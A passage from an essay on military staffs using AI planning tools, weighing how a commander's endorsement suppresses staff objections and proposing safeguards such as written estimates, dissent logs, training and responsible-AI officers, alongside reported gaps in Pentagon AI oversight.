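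Now suppose the commander's praise cuts all objections to a third, and that each check takes 30 minutes and always reveals a flaw if there is one.

| Per 100 plans | Engineer speaks freely | After the endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objections | 15 | 5 |
| Flawed plans caught | 6 | 2 |
| Flawed plans that pass without objection | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of a flaw when the engineer objects | 40% | 40% |
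| Chance of a flaw when the engineer is silent | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Time spent on checks | 7.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

In both columns, the brigade spends 75 minutes on checks for each flaw it catches. With the endorsement, it spends five fewer hours on checks across 100 plans and lets four more flawed plans through.

The commander would find this hard to notice, because the objections she still hears are right as often as before, and with fewer interruptions, planning seems to be going better. But she now learns almost nothing from the engineer's silence. When the engineer speaks freely, silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. After the endorsement, silence lowers that chance only to 8.4 percent.

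Using the same figures, if the chance of a flaw is 40 percent, a 30-minute check saves time on average when the flaw would delay the brigade by more than 75 minutes. A collapsed bridge would delay it far longer and probably kill people. Checking every plan, whether or not anyone objects, takes 50 hours per 100 plans, or five hours for each flaw. That may still be worthwhile for river crossings, but not for plans to move the field kitchen.

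These results depend on the assumption that the endorsement suppresses good and bad objections equally. If the engineer drops the weakest objections first, the brigade loses less. It could lose more if the engineer drops the ones that are hardest to prove in a meeting, such as doubts about what lies under water. Real checks also miss things, particularly at night.

### Hearing the staff before the commander and the tool

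The easiest safeguard is for the commander to speak last, which takes no extra time because the commander says the same things in a different order. Commanders still have to give guidance at the start, so they can hold back only their view of the recommendation. The brigade commander can tell the staff that she needs tanks across by dawn and can accept some risk to vehicles, then keep her opinion of the bridge and the tool to herself until the engineer and the logistics officer have given theirs.

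Waiting to speak works less well if everyone already knows what the commander thinks. An essay on The Cove imagines "Niner+", an AI agent that has trained with a battlegroup commander for years and whose advice conflicts with that of an intelligence officer who arrived a few weeks ago. The essay predicts that decisions would shift towards the commander and the agent, and that the staff would gradually lose influence. This is speculation, but a commander who trusts the software more than the officer won't hide that by waiting to speak. The staff would need to see her change her mind occasionally.

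A stronger safeguard is to collect the staff's estimates before anyone sees the tool's output. Each section writes down which crossing it prefers, its main worry, and what fact would change its mind. In the experiments on AI advice, people who answered first had a position of their own to defend. Similarly, an engineer who has already written "nobody has inspected the piers since June" is less likely to skip over the tool's reassuring paragraph about the piers.

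The estimates delay the plan. If five sections each take 20 minutes at the same time, the tool's plan waits 20 minutes and the staff spends 100 minutes of work. Over 100 plans, the waiting adds up to about 33 hours. Suppose the estimates brought the engineer's objections back up from 5 to 15, which would catch four more flaws. Catching each of those flaws would then take more than eight hours of waiting, plus 75 minutes of checks. If the commander could get the same result by speaking last, she would need time only for the checks.

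That comparison makes the estimates look slightly worse than they are, because sections do some of this work during mission analysis anyway, and the estimates may reveal an option that the tool never mentioned. Still, they make most sense for plans whose failure would be very serious. When time is short, the commander could ask only the sections that know a fact that could ruin the plan. For a river crossing, these are engineers and logistics.

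Estimates can also become an empty routine. Busy officers may write "bridge, no concerns" every time, or quietly ask the tool first and copy its answer. An officer who has committed to the ford in writing may also be slow to accept good advice about the bridge. Asking officers what fact would change their minds should help with both problems, because the question is hard to answer without thinking about the river.

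None of this works without a staff. The tool in the British training case is meant to free up several staff officers' posts and shrink the forward headquarters. A smaller headquarters is harder for the enemy to find, which is a serious advantage. But if one of those posts belongs to the engineer, nobody will ask about the flood. Anyone who calculates the savings from such a tool should weigh them against the objections lost with those posts.

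### Recording objections and requiring a second check

Staff could record dissent in the planning log, much as German officers once entered it in the war diary. The entry need not record who was right. For the bridge, it could read: "Engineer questioned April survey. Commander approved check. Depth at piers normal." If 100 plans draw 15 objections and each takes two minutes to log, the entries take half an hour in total.

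The log should also identify the model and include the prompt, so that a reader can see whether the commander told the tool she preferred the bridge. The Cove proposes a similar record for AI-recommended strikes, naming the model, its stated confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. Units would pass these records up so that a higher headquarters could look for patterns.

Passing the records up matters because a single brigade would learn very little from its own log. The brigade at Fort Polk produced three orders in its exercise. At that rate it would take more than 30 exercises to collect 100 plans, and the tool would have changed many times by then. A corps or an army could pool the records and find out how often objections to each tool were correct, which nobody knows yet.

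If a division treated the number of recorded objections as proof of a healthy culture, brigades would soon inflate that number. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties to please superiors who measured progress by body count. Only 2 percent of American commanders in a later study thought the measure effective. It is safer to use the log to learn about the tool than to grade the staff. The log could also discourage a nervous engineer who would rather mention a doubt than have it written down, so the commander should still accept unrecorded objections.

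The Cove also suggests requiring a second person to approve, within a time limit, any AI-recommended strike above a set level of danger. A planning staff could similarly require a second source for any single fact that would wreck the plan if it were wrong, such as the strength of the bridge. Most details of the march order would not need one. A second signature would be much less useful, because the second officer may assume that the first one checked, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

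The article's draft script for legal officers includes a question any staff could use: "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The question lets an officer raise a doubt without first deciding whether the doubt is an objection.

### Training and responsible-AI officers

Better training would help staff object to the right things. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training for operators of decision-support tools, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends certifying units repeatedly, since a tool that works in one setting may fail in another. Similarly, under paragraph 129 of JSP 936, training should help users to "calibrate their trust" and should include unusual cases that put the human and the machine under strain.

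For the bridge, calibration means knowing, for example, that the tool is good at estimating travel times but poor at detecting that a survey is out of date. Commanders need this knowledge at least as much as operators, because commanders endorse the tool. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include commanders in their training proposal, and the British paragraph covers people who decide how to employ AI systems. A useful exercise would be to give a brigade a plan with a planted flaw, have the commander praise the plan, and see who speaks up.

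American company commanders have certified that they held mandatory training when they had no time for it, and they might do the same with a recurring AI certificate. The certificate could also go out of date within weeks if the software changes as often as the Pentagon intends. A two-hour exercise with a planted flaw each time a unit receives a new model would probably do more good than an annual slideshow, and would be harder to fake.

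CSET also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on existing unit safety officers. This officer would spread knowledge about the tools, document flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. Britain has appointed such officers at a much higher level, with a Responsible AI Senior Officer now in each major organisation in the ministry, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. An engineer with a doubt about one bridge at midnight is unlikely to call someone who oversees a whole organisation.

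Even the Pentagon's central oversight of AI is thin. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported from the October audit that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems they would have liked to discuss with the others.

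The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations that it define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies, so the empty posts don't prove that brigades are unsupervised. But the auditors also found gaps at that level. They asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so these 10 can't show how common the gaps are.

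The Pentagon's operational test office has also lost staff. In a separate 2026 report, GAO warned that the cuts would make it hard for the office to oversee whether weapons work as they should. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that some of the remaining staff now assess systems outside their expertise. The GAO report covers weapons, not planning software, but a brigade that cannot count on outside testers has more need to hear its own engineer's doubts.

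A responsible-AI officer in the brigade would face a worse version of the engineer's problem. The engineer questions one plan, while this officer might have to report that the commander's favourite tool is unreliable, and the commander would probably write or review the officer's performance report. Most units would also give the role to a captain who already has another job. The officer could still do useful routine work, such as telling the staff which model the tool now runs on and which mistakes other brigades have found. Reports of serious faults should go to a responsible-AI officer at division, because the brigade commander does not write that officer's performance report.
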